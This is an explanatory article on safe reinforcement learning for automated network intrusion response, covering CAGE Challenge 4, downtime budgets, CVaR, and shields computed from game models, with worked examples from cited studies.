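# Action shields, budget limits and conditional value at risk in reinforcement learning for network defence

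## Automated intrusion response and what it means to keep it safe

Intrusion response is the part of computer security that starts once an attacker may already be inside a network. A person or program has to decide whether to leave a suspicious machine running, investigate it further, or take it out of service. In large organisations, this is the job of a security operations centre, a team that sorts through alerts and acts on the few that matter. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, describe playbooks already in production use, which are scripts that detect a known attack signature and then isolate the machine or reimage it (wipe it and reinstall it from a clean copy) without human involvement.

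Domain experts have to write the rules for such systems by hand, which Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, calls error-prone and inefficient. Researchers have therefore tried to build programs that learn the rules instead. A response agent is a program that chooses defensive actions on a network, and reinforcement learning has been the main method for training one for about five years. Rice and colleagues know of no production system whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and almost all the evidence that such a system could work comes from simulators and small testbeds.

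Most responses that hurt an attacker can also hurt the organisation. Reinstalling a server takes it off the network, and blocking a network zone shuts out staff along with intruders. Hammar's example of a response objective is to mitigate attacks quickly while keeping services running, two goals that conflict. Designers have three main devices for keeping services running. An action shield blocks or replaces actions that would break a stated safety rule. A budget limits the total disruption over a fixed period. An objective based on conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Whether any of these keeps an agent "safe" depends on which of at least five meanings the word has for a network with uptime targets.

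### One alert and the possible responses

*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) uses the case study of a company whose staff submit their working hours through a payroll system with a web front end, an authentication server and a database server. Suppose an alert flags a suspicious process on the database server. The alert alone does not show whether the process belongs to an intruder who came in through an employee's laptop or is a backup job that moves data in an unusual way.

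The table lists the agent's options. The action names and durations come from TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a simulated network on which researchers compare response agents. A step is the simulator's unit of time.

| Response | Simulator action | Steps | Effect on the attacker | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Monitor or Sleep | 1 | None | None directly |
| Investigate | Analyse | 2 | None directly; yields information on suspicious files | None directly |
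| Set a trap | DeployDecoy | 2 | An exploit against the decoy service fails and raises an alert | None; users do not visit decoys |
| Remove a process | Remove | 3 | Stops the processes that monitoring has flagged, and only those | The host stays up, but a wrongly flagged program stops |
| Reimage the host | Restore | 5 | Returns the host to a known good state | Nobody can work on the host until it returns |
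| Block a zone | BlockTraffic | 1 | Cuts traffic to and from the zone | Cuts legitimate traffic on the same routes |

The defender has reason to act early. In CAGE Challenge 4, an intruder who already has an ordinary account on a machine needs two steps to gain administrator rights and two more to disrupt the service there. Reimaging the machine takes five steps, so even a reimage that starts the moment the intruder arrives finishes one step after the fastest possible attack. A reimage that waits for an investigation finishes three steps after it.

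However, employees cannot submit their time sheets while the payroll database reinstalls, and if the process was a backup job, they have lost the service for nothing. Removing the process keeps the server up but leaves behind whatever the monitoring missed. A block takes one step to impose but lasts until somebody lifts it, so its duration in the table does not show how long users go without the service.

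### How an agent learns a policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns what to do by acting and receiving a score. At each step, it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

The standard model behind this is the Markov decision process (MDP). Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, define it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the network can be in and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R is the set of possible rewards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards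 count for less. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the network got there. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come. The sum usually runs over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Real networks have no such finish and nobody resets them afterwards. Hicks and colleagues warn that cutting time into episodes biases an agent towards short-term wins, and the choice of episode also matters for uptime targets, which run over months.

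An MDP assumes that the agent can see the state, whereas a network defender sees alerts. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations Ω and a rule O(o | s, a) that gives the probability of each observation, while the true state stays hidden. The alert rates in CAGE Challenge 4 show how wide the gap can be. A quiet scan by the attacker raises an alert with probability 25%, a loud scan with probability 75%, and an ordinary user action with probability 1%. Suppose the attacker is quietly scanning one machine in a hundred while staff work normally on the other 99. The probability that a given alert comes from the attacker is then

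(0.01 × 0.25) / (0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.20

so four alerts in five are false, although a user action sets one off only 1% of the time.

Designers write the reward by hand. In a typical scheme, given by Hicks and colleagues, the agent receives −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for not intervening. Suppose that the −2 applies at every step while the host is compromised, that an intruder left alone would stay ten more steps, and that restoring the host removes the intruder at once. If the host is compromised with probability p, waiting has an expected reward of 0.1 − 20p and restoring has a reward of −1. Restoring is better whenever p exceeds 5.5%, so an agent that had learned this scheme perfectly would restore a host that was 94% likely to be clean.

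Raising the penalty for a reimage would move that threshold, but it would not cap the number of reimages per month, which would still depend on how many alerts arrive. For this reason, much of the work on safe response measures an action's operational harm as a separate cost, outside the reward.

Learning also requires exploration, which means trying actions whose effects are uncertain. An agent that never reimages a server gets no data on what reimaging does. On a working network, each trial would affect real users, and Hicks and colleagues give this as the reason that training in a simulator is standard.

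### CybORG and CAGE Challenge 4

The most common simulator in this research is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. TTCP, a defence research programme shared by Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, uses it to run a series of public competitions called CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation). The fourth opened in February 2024. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, presents it as a test of several learning agents defending an enterprise network at once.

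In the scenario, a hostile state wants to disrupt drone operations at a military base. Five agents defend seven security zones. Four of them have one zone each, and the fifth has all three headquarters zones. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, so the defended part of the network has between 28 and 112 machines, depending on the episode. A scripted attacker starts in a contractor's undefended network and never loses its foothold there. The defenders can contain the attack but not end it, so they need to keep responding through all 500 steps of an episode.

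Scripted users work on the machines, contact services, trigger false alerts and occasionally open a phishing email. The defenders start at zero and lose points when users cannot work or when the attacker disrupts a service. The amounts depend on the phase of the mission. While the first deployed network's mission is active, the defenders lose 10 points when a user's local work fails in its operational zone, the same as for a successful attack there. The score therefore includes some of the harm that responses do to users. Rice and colleagues also found a penalty of one point per Restore that is missing from the reward tables in the challenge's documentation. For KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers use as a reference, this penalty made up 41.4% of the total loss. Because the score combines the attacker's damage with the defenders' own disruption, it cannot be used to measure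 either one separately.

Actions take time, so an agent may still be busy with one when its next order arrives. The simulator silently drops that order, and Rice and colleagues found that a dropped Restore still incurs a one-point penalty. An agent can therefore order more reimages than are carried out, which matters when the number of reimages is limited.

### Outages that defenders cause

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows machines for signs of attack. About 8.5 million machines crashed (McManus, 2024, *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI*). Mint's *How AWS‑style cloud outages could hamper the AI march* lists aviation, banking and government systems among those affected.

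CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 input fields, when the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. A rule in the July update did specify a value, so the sensor read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. A validation program had passed the update because it also assumed there would be 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's remedies include staged deployment, in which an update reaches a small group of machines first. By 29 July about 99% of the sensors were back online.

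The case involved neither a learning agent nor an attacker. It is relevant because a safety check ran as designed and approved the change based on a false assumption about the system. A shield computed from a model of a network can fail in the same way. In November 2026 the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to patching that followed an alert about software flaws AI had helped to find, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, published by KSL.

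### From service targets to costs

Availability is the fraction of time that a service works correctly. If a service is down for D minutes in a period of T minutes, its availability is A = 1 − D/T. A service-level objective is a numerical target for a measure such as availability, for example 99.9% over 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so this objective permits 43.2 minutes of downtime.

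Suppose the payroll database runs on a single machine and each reimage takes it down for d minutes. The largest number of reimages that the target allows is

N = ⌊(1 − A) × T / d⌋

where A is now the target and the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 5 this gives eight reimages, which use 40 minutes, and a ninth breaks the target. At 99% the same formula allows 86. At 99.99% the whole allowance is 4.32 minutes and the agent may not reimage the server even once. All of this assumes that nothing else goes wrong in the month. A disk failure that takes the service down for 20 minutes leaves room for four reimages.

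Simulators measure time in steps, which must be converted into minutes with care. If one step of CAGE Challenge 4 represented one minute, a Restore would take five minutes, as in the example, and an episode would last 8 hours and 20 minutes. An agent that reimaged the payroll database once per episode would look restrained in any one episode, but over the month the server would be down for 5 minutes in every 500, which is 99% availability and ten times the permitted downtime.

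Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, converts the downtime target into a limit of 50 Restore actions per episode across all five agents. This count is a cost proxy, an easily recorded stand-in for the real harm, but it treats all machines alike. The budget allows reimaging 50 different laptops once each or the payroll database 50 times, though the latter would put that one service out of action for 250 of the 500 steps. Silva presents the limit as a stress-test threshold for the simulator and expects a real organisation to derive its own from its service-level objectives.

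A rule on change approval needs a different kind of cost. Suppose company policy forbids any firewall change without an approved request. Let the cost cₜ be 1 if the agent changes the firewall without approval at step t, and 0 otherwise. The policy requires cₜ = 0 at every step, so the budget is zero. Silva's version measures the load on the approval process by counting every block and unblock, approved or not, and permits 20 per episode. An agent that makes nineteen unapproved changes stays within that limit but breaks the policy nineteen times, while one that makes twenty-one approved changes exceeds the limit without breaking the policy. Because lifting a block also counts as a change, a budget of 20 allows only ten temporary blocks.

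Limiting unjustified responses requires deciding what counts as a justification. Silva assigns a cost of 1 to a Restore when the agent's observation contains no alert, with a budget of 10 per episode. This test is lenient because it adds up the alerts from every machine the agent watches, so an alert on a receptionist's laptop is enough to justify reimaging the payroll database. A stricter cost could apply to any reimage of a machine that is less than 50% likely to be compromised. Under the alert rates worked out earlier, one alert would not be enough, because it implies only a 20% chance of compromise. An auditor with hindsight might instead count the reimages of machines that turned out to be clean. The choice affects the result. Rice and colleagues got different figures when they scored the same Restores against the true state of the network and against the evidence in the defender's observations.

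Some organisations might prefer to limit the share of reimages that are unjustified, for instance to one in ten. This limit can also be expressed as a sum that must not exceed zero, where each unjustified reimage adds 0.9 and each justified one subtracts 0.1.

### Five meanings of a met target

Let C be the total cost over an episode (or a month) and B the budget. These definitions leave open how often, and in what sense, C has to stay within B. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) sorts constraints into types, including limits at every step and limits on expected totals, the probability of failure and measures of risk such as CVaR. Silva adds a test of each episode separately. Together these give five readings of "the target is met". In the table, E[C] is the average of C over many episodes, δ is a small probability that the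 operator chooses, and d is here a limit on the cost of a single step.

| The target is met … | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| at every step | cₜ ≤ d for every t | The agent never changes the firewall without approval |
| in every episode | C ≤ B, always | No month has more than eight reimages |
| on average | E[C] ≤ B | Over many months the average is at most eight |
| with a stated probability | Pr(C > B) ≤ δ | At most 5% of months have more than eight |
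| in the mean of the worst cases | CVaR of C ≤ B | The worst 10% of months average at most eight |

Consider a policy that costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 400 in the remaining 10%, under a budget of 50. It might do nothing on quiet days and repeatedly reimage nearly every machine once the alerts pass some level. Its mean cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 400 = 40, which is within the budget, but one episode in ten costs eight times the budget. The violation rate, the share of episodes that exceed the budget, is 10%, which satisfies a limit of δ = 10% but not one of 5%. The mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes is 400. A limit on single steps might not prevent this, because 400 reimages spread over 500 steps need never exceed one per step.

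Two other policies help to separate the measures.

| Policy | Mean cost | Violation rate (budget 50) | Mean of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 90% of episodes, 400 in 10% | 40 | 10% | 400 |
| 49 in 90% of episodes, 51 in 10% | 49.2 | 10% | 51 |
| 45 in every episode | 45 | 0% | 45 |

The first policy has the best mean cost of the three. The violation rate does not distinguish it from the second policy, which exceeds the budget by only one unit, because the rate ignores the size of a breach. The last column separates them, but its values depend on how much of the distribution counts as "worst". The first policy averages exactly 50 over the worst 80% of episodes, so it passes again by that measure.

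A policy can meet a budget on average and still exceed it in most episodes. One that uses 51 units of a 50-unit budget in 98% of episodes, and none in the other 2%, has a mean of 49.98. In Silva's study, the training objective limits the expected total, but the main safety result is the violation rate per episode, and a good value on the first does not imply a good value on the second. Short tests can also miss violations. The 0-or-400 policy exceeds the budget in 10% of episodes, so a ten-episode test would show no breach with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%.

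Shields address the first meaning, because at each step they remove the actions that would break the rule according to a model of the network. Budgets, as reinforcement learning normally uses them, address the average, because training raises the penalty on each unit of cost until the expected total falls within the limit. Making the limit hold in every episode requires an added cut-off on accumulated cost. CVaR addresses the mean of the worst cases. None of the three is designed specifically to limit the probability of a breach, but Kushwaha and colleagues describe a way to express that limit as a budget. If an episode has a cost of 1 when a failure occurs and 0 otherwise, its expected cost equals the probability of failure.

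## Action shields computed from a known network model

For many rules that must hold at every step, a shield has to block actions that would let an attacker force a violation later, as well as actions that break the rule immediately. Suppose at least three of five machines must stay in service. A defender who has taken two offline has not broken the rule, but may have no way left to stop an intruder from disabling a third. To identify such actions, the shield has to consider everything the attacker could do afterwards, which requires a model of the network.

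In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute such a shield for a learning agent. Their method turns a written rule and a model into a table of the actions permitted in each situation. The table exists before training starts, so it restricts the agent's exploration from the first step.

### From a written rule to a table

The rule has to be in a form that software can process. Alshiekh and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank with an inflow valve. The tank must never run dry, G(level > 0), or overflow, G(level < 100). To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for three seconds. For closing the valve, this part of the rule is

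G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that.

Software translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads events one at a time. Its state records the part of the history the rule depends on, which here is how recently the valve moved. Any violation leads to an error state.

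Another automaton describes what the system can do. In the tank's model, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, such as the heater's energy use, which the agent learns. But it must include every relevant behaviour possible in the real system.

The next step combines the two automata into a game. The environment picks any outcome that the model allows, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The winning region W is the set of positions from which the agent can keep the rule for ever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that stay inside it:

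permitted(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where g is the position in the game, l is the latest observation and δ gives the position that follows.

For the tank, the resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and nothing flows out. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank to its limit. A check on the current level alone would allow this, because 94 litres is still below the limit.

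Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule and never runs out of permitted actions, provided the system behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some system consistent with the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. In the game, the agent counts as having won if the system does something the model rules out, so the guarantee lapses at that moment.

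In their tests, a simulated car without a shield still crashed into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In an Atari game, the shield prevented violations but left the agent's performance unchanged. Two further tests, with a robot on a grid, used shields computed from exact models. The lack of violations in those two tests confirms that the construction works, but it is not evidence about approximate models, and a model of a company network is likely to be approximate.

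### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any action not on the list. Both use the same winning region and give the same guarantee, but they affect learning differently.

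A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that several common algorithms have versions that do. The agent then always carries out the action it chose, so the algorithm credits each reward to the action that produced it.

A post-shield works with any agent, even one that has finished training, but it makes rewards harder to assign. Suppose the agent chooses to isolate the payroll database and the shield substitutes a scan. If the agent credits the scan's result to isolation, it learns a false value for isolating databases. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield chose. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider giving the rejected action either a penalty or the same reward as its replacement. With either option, the final policy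 may still contain forbidden actions, so the operator has to keep the shield on after training.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the post-shield takes the first one that is permitted. In one grid test, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. Replacing actions can therefore reduce performance even when it preserves safety.

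### A network of five hosts

*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) applied the method to a small network under attack. The network has a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server, joined by six one-way links along which an intruder can spread. One link runs from the gateway to the workstation, bypassing the web server, and represents a forgotten VPN setting. An intruder can reach the backup server only through the database.

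Each host is Clean, Compromised (the attacker has access and the defender doesn't know), Detected, Isolated or Destroyed. The attacker and defender take turns, and on each turn a side either takes one action on one host or does nothing.

| Action | Side | Effect on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Defender | Compromised becomes Detected |
| Isolate | Defender | Clean, Compromised or Detected becomes Isolated |
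| Restore | Defender | Isolated becomes Clean |
| Fix | Defender | Destroyed becomes Clean |
| Spread | Attacker | Clean becomes Compromised, if a host that links to it is Compromised or Detected |
| Destroy | Attacker | Compromised or Detected becomes Destroyed |

Restore here means reconnecting an isolated host, not reimaging it as in CAGE Challenge 4.

The defender's rule has two parts. The database and the backup must never both be Compromised, Detected or Destroyed, and at least three hosts must be active, meaning neither Isolated nor Destroyed. In temporal logic, with DB and BK for the two servers, this is

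G ¬(DB is bad ∧ BK is bad) ∧ G(active ≥ 3)

where "bad" stands for those three conditions. A separate rule limits the attacker to two Destroy actions. It does not tell the defender to do anything. It removes the attacker's further Destroy actions from the game.

Three small automata keep track of these rules. The first has three states, for neither, one or both critical servers being bad. The second has two, for enough active hosts and too few. The third has four and counts the attacker's Destroy actions. The number of positions in the game is therefore

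5⁵ × 2 × (3 × 2) × 4 = 150,000

The first factor covers the conditions of the five hosts, and the second records whose turn it is.

### Working backwards from violations

Software finds the winning region by starting from the violations and working backwards. In each round, it adds two sorts of position to the set of lost ones:

- positions where the attacker is to move and at least one allowed move leads to a lost position
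- positions where the defender is to move and every move leads to a lost position

The process stops when a round adds nothing new. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of positions and moves.

| Round | Positions added | Total lost |
|---|---|---|
| Start (rule already broken) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 19,238 | 119,238 |
| 2 | 6,392 | 125,630 |
| 3 | 256 | 125,886 |
| 4 | 384 | 126,270 |

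This leaves 23,730 winning positions, or 15.8% of the total, including the initial position, in which the attacker holds only the gateway. Hsain and Almuhammadi call this result a certificate, meaning that a strategy exists that keeps the rule against every attacker the model allows. If the initial position had been a losing one, that would have proved that no such strategy exists.

Round 1 includes positions where two hosts are out of service, a third is Compromised, and the attacker moves next and has a Destroy action left, so the attacker can break the rule in one action. It also includes positions where the attacker holds the database and can spread to a clean backup.

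Suppose that in round 2 the web server and the workstation are Isolated, the attacker holds the database, the backup is clean and the defender is to move. The defender can keep the attacker from reaching the backup only by isolating the database or the backup, and either action leaves only two active hosts. The position is already lost because of earlier isolations, although neither part of the rule has been broken yet.

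The starting figure of 100,000 is not very informative about the network, because the count includes every combination of the defender's automata states equally often, even combinations that could never arise in play. Four of the six combinations record a violation, but only 1,811 of the 3,125 possible conditions of the five hosts break the rule, which is 58% rather than two thirds. The winning share of 15.8% has the same weakness, so it is useful for comparing versions of this model but is not the probability that a defence succeeds.

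### How isolation uses up availability

Hsain and Almuhammadi illustrate the game with a short sequence of moves. The web server and the backup stay clean throughout.

| Move | Gateway | Workstation | Database | Active hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Compromised | Clean | Clean | 5 |
| 1. Attacker spreads to the workstation | Compromised | Compromised | Clean | 5 |
| 2. Defender monitors the workstation | Compromised | Detected | Clean | 5 |
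| 3. Attacker spreads to the database | Compromised | Detected | Compromised | 5 |
| 4. Defender isolates the database | Compromised | Detected | Isolated | 4 |
| 5. Attacker destroys the workstation | Compromised | Destroyed | Isolated | 3 |

After the third move, the attacker is one step from the backup. Of the defender's 25 actions, only isolating the database or isolating the backup keeps the game winnable. Both reduce the number of active hosts, because the rule treats a host the defender disconnects the same as one the attacker destroys. The network has five hosts and at least three must stay active, so the two sides together can take only two out of service.

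After the fifth move, losing one more host would break the rule. The attacker still holds the gateway and has one Destroy action left, so the defender has to bring a host back at once, for example by repairing the workstation. Isolating the gateway, the natural reaction to a compromised machine, would break the rule immediately. Monitoring it or doing nothing would let the attacker break the rule on the next move.

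If the network ever leaves the winning region, the shield has no safe action to offer. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined fallback for such cases, such as braking for a car or landing for a drone. A network has no obvious equivalent, since a defender who does nothing in this position loses.

### Five certified networks

Hsain and Almuhammadi also solved four variants of the game. To compare how well the network withstood attack, they trained a defender and an attacker against each other by reinforcement learning, both limited to moves the shield permits. The second-to-last column gives the average share of the defender's actions that the shield permits. The last column gives the mean share of clean hosts over the final 200 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. Isolated hosts do not count as clean.

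| Variant | Winning positions | Permitted actions | Clean hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 23,730 | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| More links (13 in place of 6) | 23,310 | 70.7% | 22.7% |
| No limit on Destroy actions | 20,526 | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Only two active hosts required | 33,966 | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| VPN bypass removed | 23,858 | 73.3% | 80.7% |

All five variants are certified. The variant with more links and the one without the bypass differ by only 548 winning positions out of 150,000, but the defender keeps 22.7% of hosts clean with more links and 80.7% without the bypass. Extra links let the attacker spread faster without removing any of the defender's actions, and the rule allows this as long as the database and backup are never bad at the same time.

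The certificate is easy to obtain for this rule. The defender can isolate the database on the first turn, never reconnect it, and repair any host that the attacker destroys. The database then never counts as bad, so the first part of the rule holds. At most two hosts are out of service at once, so the second part holds too. This strategy works however the hosts are linked, even if the attacker has unlimited Destroy actions. It would explain why all 90 randomly generated networks that Hsain and Almuhammadi tested under the same rules were certified.

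On the reference network, this strategy can end with the attacker in control of the gateway, the web server and the workstation, and the database permanently offline. Only one host in five is clean, but the rule still holds forever because it counts a compromised host as active and does not require the database to be available. A stricter rule could require availability, but a certificate might then be impossible to obtain.

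A larger winning region is not necessarily better. Requiring two active hosts instead of three adds more than 10,000 winning positions, but only because the organisation accepts more downtime. Removing the bypass adds 128 without relaxing the rule, and it gives the best result in the last column.

The clean-host figures do not show the best possible defence, because under the published training settings the learners still chose a random permitted action in about one move in ten during the final episodes. The figures also depend on the length of training. The attacker with unlimited Destroy actions did less damage than the limited one until episode 1,769, and more after that. Hsain and Almuhammadi attribute this to early exploration, when the unlimited attacker spent more of its moves destroying hosts and fewer spreading.

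### What the certificate assumes

In the model, every action works. Monitor always finds the intruder, and a host that returns from isolation is always clean. On a real network, a scan can miss an intruder and a repair can leave a hidden way back in. When outcomes are uncertain, a shield can rarely rule out a violation, so it has to limit the probability of one.

Full observation is a strong assumption. The shield's table has separate entries for a Clean host and for one that the attacker holds without the defender's knowledge, so looking up the permitted actions requires information that the defender, by definition, does not have. After the third move in the example, the database is Compromised but not Detected. If the shield treated it as Clean, it would permit actions that lose the game. Shields for hidden states exist, but they have to rely on the information in the alerts.

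Alternating turns matter just as much, because they guarantee the defender a reply to every attack. Suppose the attacker could act twice per turn. The defender isolates the database as before, but the attacker has already spread to the web server and the workstation, and destroys both before the defender can repair either. That leaves only two hosts, even though the attacker has stayed within the limit of two Destroy actions. CAGE Challenge 4 is closer to this version of the game, since its fastest attack finishes before a reimage does.

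Of the limits on the attacker, the one on Destroy actions matters least to whether the defender can win from the initial position. The defender can still win without it, because destroying something and repairing it each take one move. However, removing the limit cuts the share of actions the defender is permitted from 71.8% to 46.3%. Removing other limits may do more harm, and a shield gives no guarantee against an attacker who exceeds the limits assumed in computing it.

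### Growth of the state space

Adding a host multiplies the number of positions by five. With the same automata, a network of n hosts has 48 × 5ⁿ positions.

| Hosts | Positions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 150,000 |
| 10 | 469 million |
| 15 | 1.5 trillion |
| 28 (smallest defended network in CAGE Challenge 4) | 1.8 × 10²¹ |

Hsain and Almuhammadi's program needed about five seconds on a laptop to work out all the moves for five hosts. Ten hosts have 3,125 times as many positions and twice as many actions in each position. At the same speed, the program would take almost nine hours for ten hosts and more than four years for fifteen. Könighofer and colleagues report that the most advanced methods can handle billions of states, enough for about eleven hosts in this model.

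The usual remedy is a smaller model that leaves out whatever the rule does not depend on, but this is difficult here because the second part of the rule counts every host. Grouping identical machines would help more. If 100 workstations had the same links and the same importance, the model would need to track only how many were in each condition, which gives about 4.6 million combinations instead of 5¹⁰⁰. However, the shield could then no longer treat one of those workstations, such as the finance director's laptop, differently from the others.

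*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into connected parts and computes shields for them in parallel. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that compresses the finished table into a decision tree. The tree takes less storage because neighbouring states often permit the same actions, but the tool still has to solve the game before it can compress the table.

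Writing the model takes additional work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) connect the shield generator Tempest to standard training software, so users no longer have to connect the two by hand. Their software also writes the model automatically for a collection of grid worlds, but for any other system, someone has to describe it in a specialised modelling language and decide what can be left out. Tempest also lists every state individually, which they say restricts it to small state spaces.

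### Checking constraints with a solver

A shield can instead check each action when the agent proposes it, without solving the whole game in advance. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) does this with a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once.

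The agent proposes an action, and the solver looks for a way to carry it out within the constraints. For example, if the agent wants more intrusion detectors switched on, the solver looks for a set of detectors that stays within the energy limit. If no such way exists, the agent receives a penalty without acting and proposes another action in the same time step. If one exists, the agent acts. A further check then compares the observed effects with the remaining constraints, and the agent receives a penalty if the effects violate them.

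This approach works on much larger networks. Dutta and colleagues tested it on simulated industrial networks of 100 and 200 devices, where the attacker wins by compromising half the devices. The trained agent lost in fewer than 1% of cases. Checking actions in advance raised its average reward by 17% to 70%, depending on the attacker and the network. Operators can also add or change a constraint without recomputing a table.

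A check of this kind does not look ahead. At the end of the five-move example, monitoring the gateway satisfies every constraint on the current state, so the check would accept it. The attacker then destroys the gateway, which breaks the rule. A shield would have blocked monitoring because it leads out of the winning region. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the same omission in tools that examine a trained policy one state at a time. They test whether the policy selects an unsafe action in a given state, but not what happens later.

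The advance check also does not cover every constraint. In the experiments, the solver checked expected energy use and whether each device had enough detectors beforehand. It checked the losses from reimaging clean devices only afterwards, when the devices were already offline. A penalty at that point may teach the agent to reimage fewer clean devices in future, but it does not prevent the outage. Dutta and colleagues report rewards and the time taken to end attacks, but not how often this later check failed.

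## Shields under uncertain models, partial observation and delay

Every action in the five-host game has a certain result. Suppose instead that one repair in a thousand fails. A defender who has isolated the database and relies on repairing whatever the attacker destroys can now lose a second host before the first is back, which leaves too few in service. A strict shield blocks any action after which the attacker might force a violation, however unlikely that is. On a real network, almost every action carries some such risk, including doing nothing. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such a shield may block most of what the agent could do.

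The alternative is to limit the probability of a violation. The main difficulty is tracking small risks that add up over a long episode.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judge an action by the risk that remains after it. Let v(a) be the lowest achievable probability of eventually breaking the rule once the agent has taken action a. The shield permits a if

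δ × v(a) ≤ v(safest action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so if the safest carries a risk of 1%, the shield permits an action with a risk of 2% and blocks one with 3%. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options. However, if some action has no risk at all, every action with any risk fails the test for any δ above 0, and the shield is as strict as before.

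Jansen and colleagues modelled opponents' behaviour by counting their moves in small training arenas and converting the counts into probabilities. They then used a model checker, a program that computes the exact risk of every action in a given model. They left out everything that affected only the reward, which made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, shielded agents broke the safety rule less often than unshielded ones and performed better. The computed risks are only as accurate as the model, and modelling a network accurately requires knowing how often attackers take each action.

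The test also does not account for the risk added by earlier actions. Suppose the total risk must stay below 10%, δ is 0.5, and the agent keeps postponing the isolation of a suspicious server. The lowest achievable risk starts at 1% and doubles with each postponement. The test permits the increases to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% because it compares each new risk only with the one before it. After four postponements, the agent can no longer meet the 10% limit, since the lowest achievable risk is 16%.

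A shield with a fixed safety threshold can let risk build up over an episode. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits an action if the agent can then get through the next h steps safely with at least a stated probability. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose safety is close to the best available. It doesn't account for risk the agent has already taken. If each ten-step stretch carries a 1% risk, a 500-step episode carries a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

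Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk without interfering with at least one safe policy. In their example, the limit is 50%, and the agent reaches one of two situations with equal probability. Each situation offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause a violation. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one situation has a total risk of 50%, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to cause a violation. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the situation that did not occur. If it blocks the harmful action, it may interfere with a safe policy, but if it permits the action in both situations, a policy can exceed the limit.

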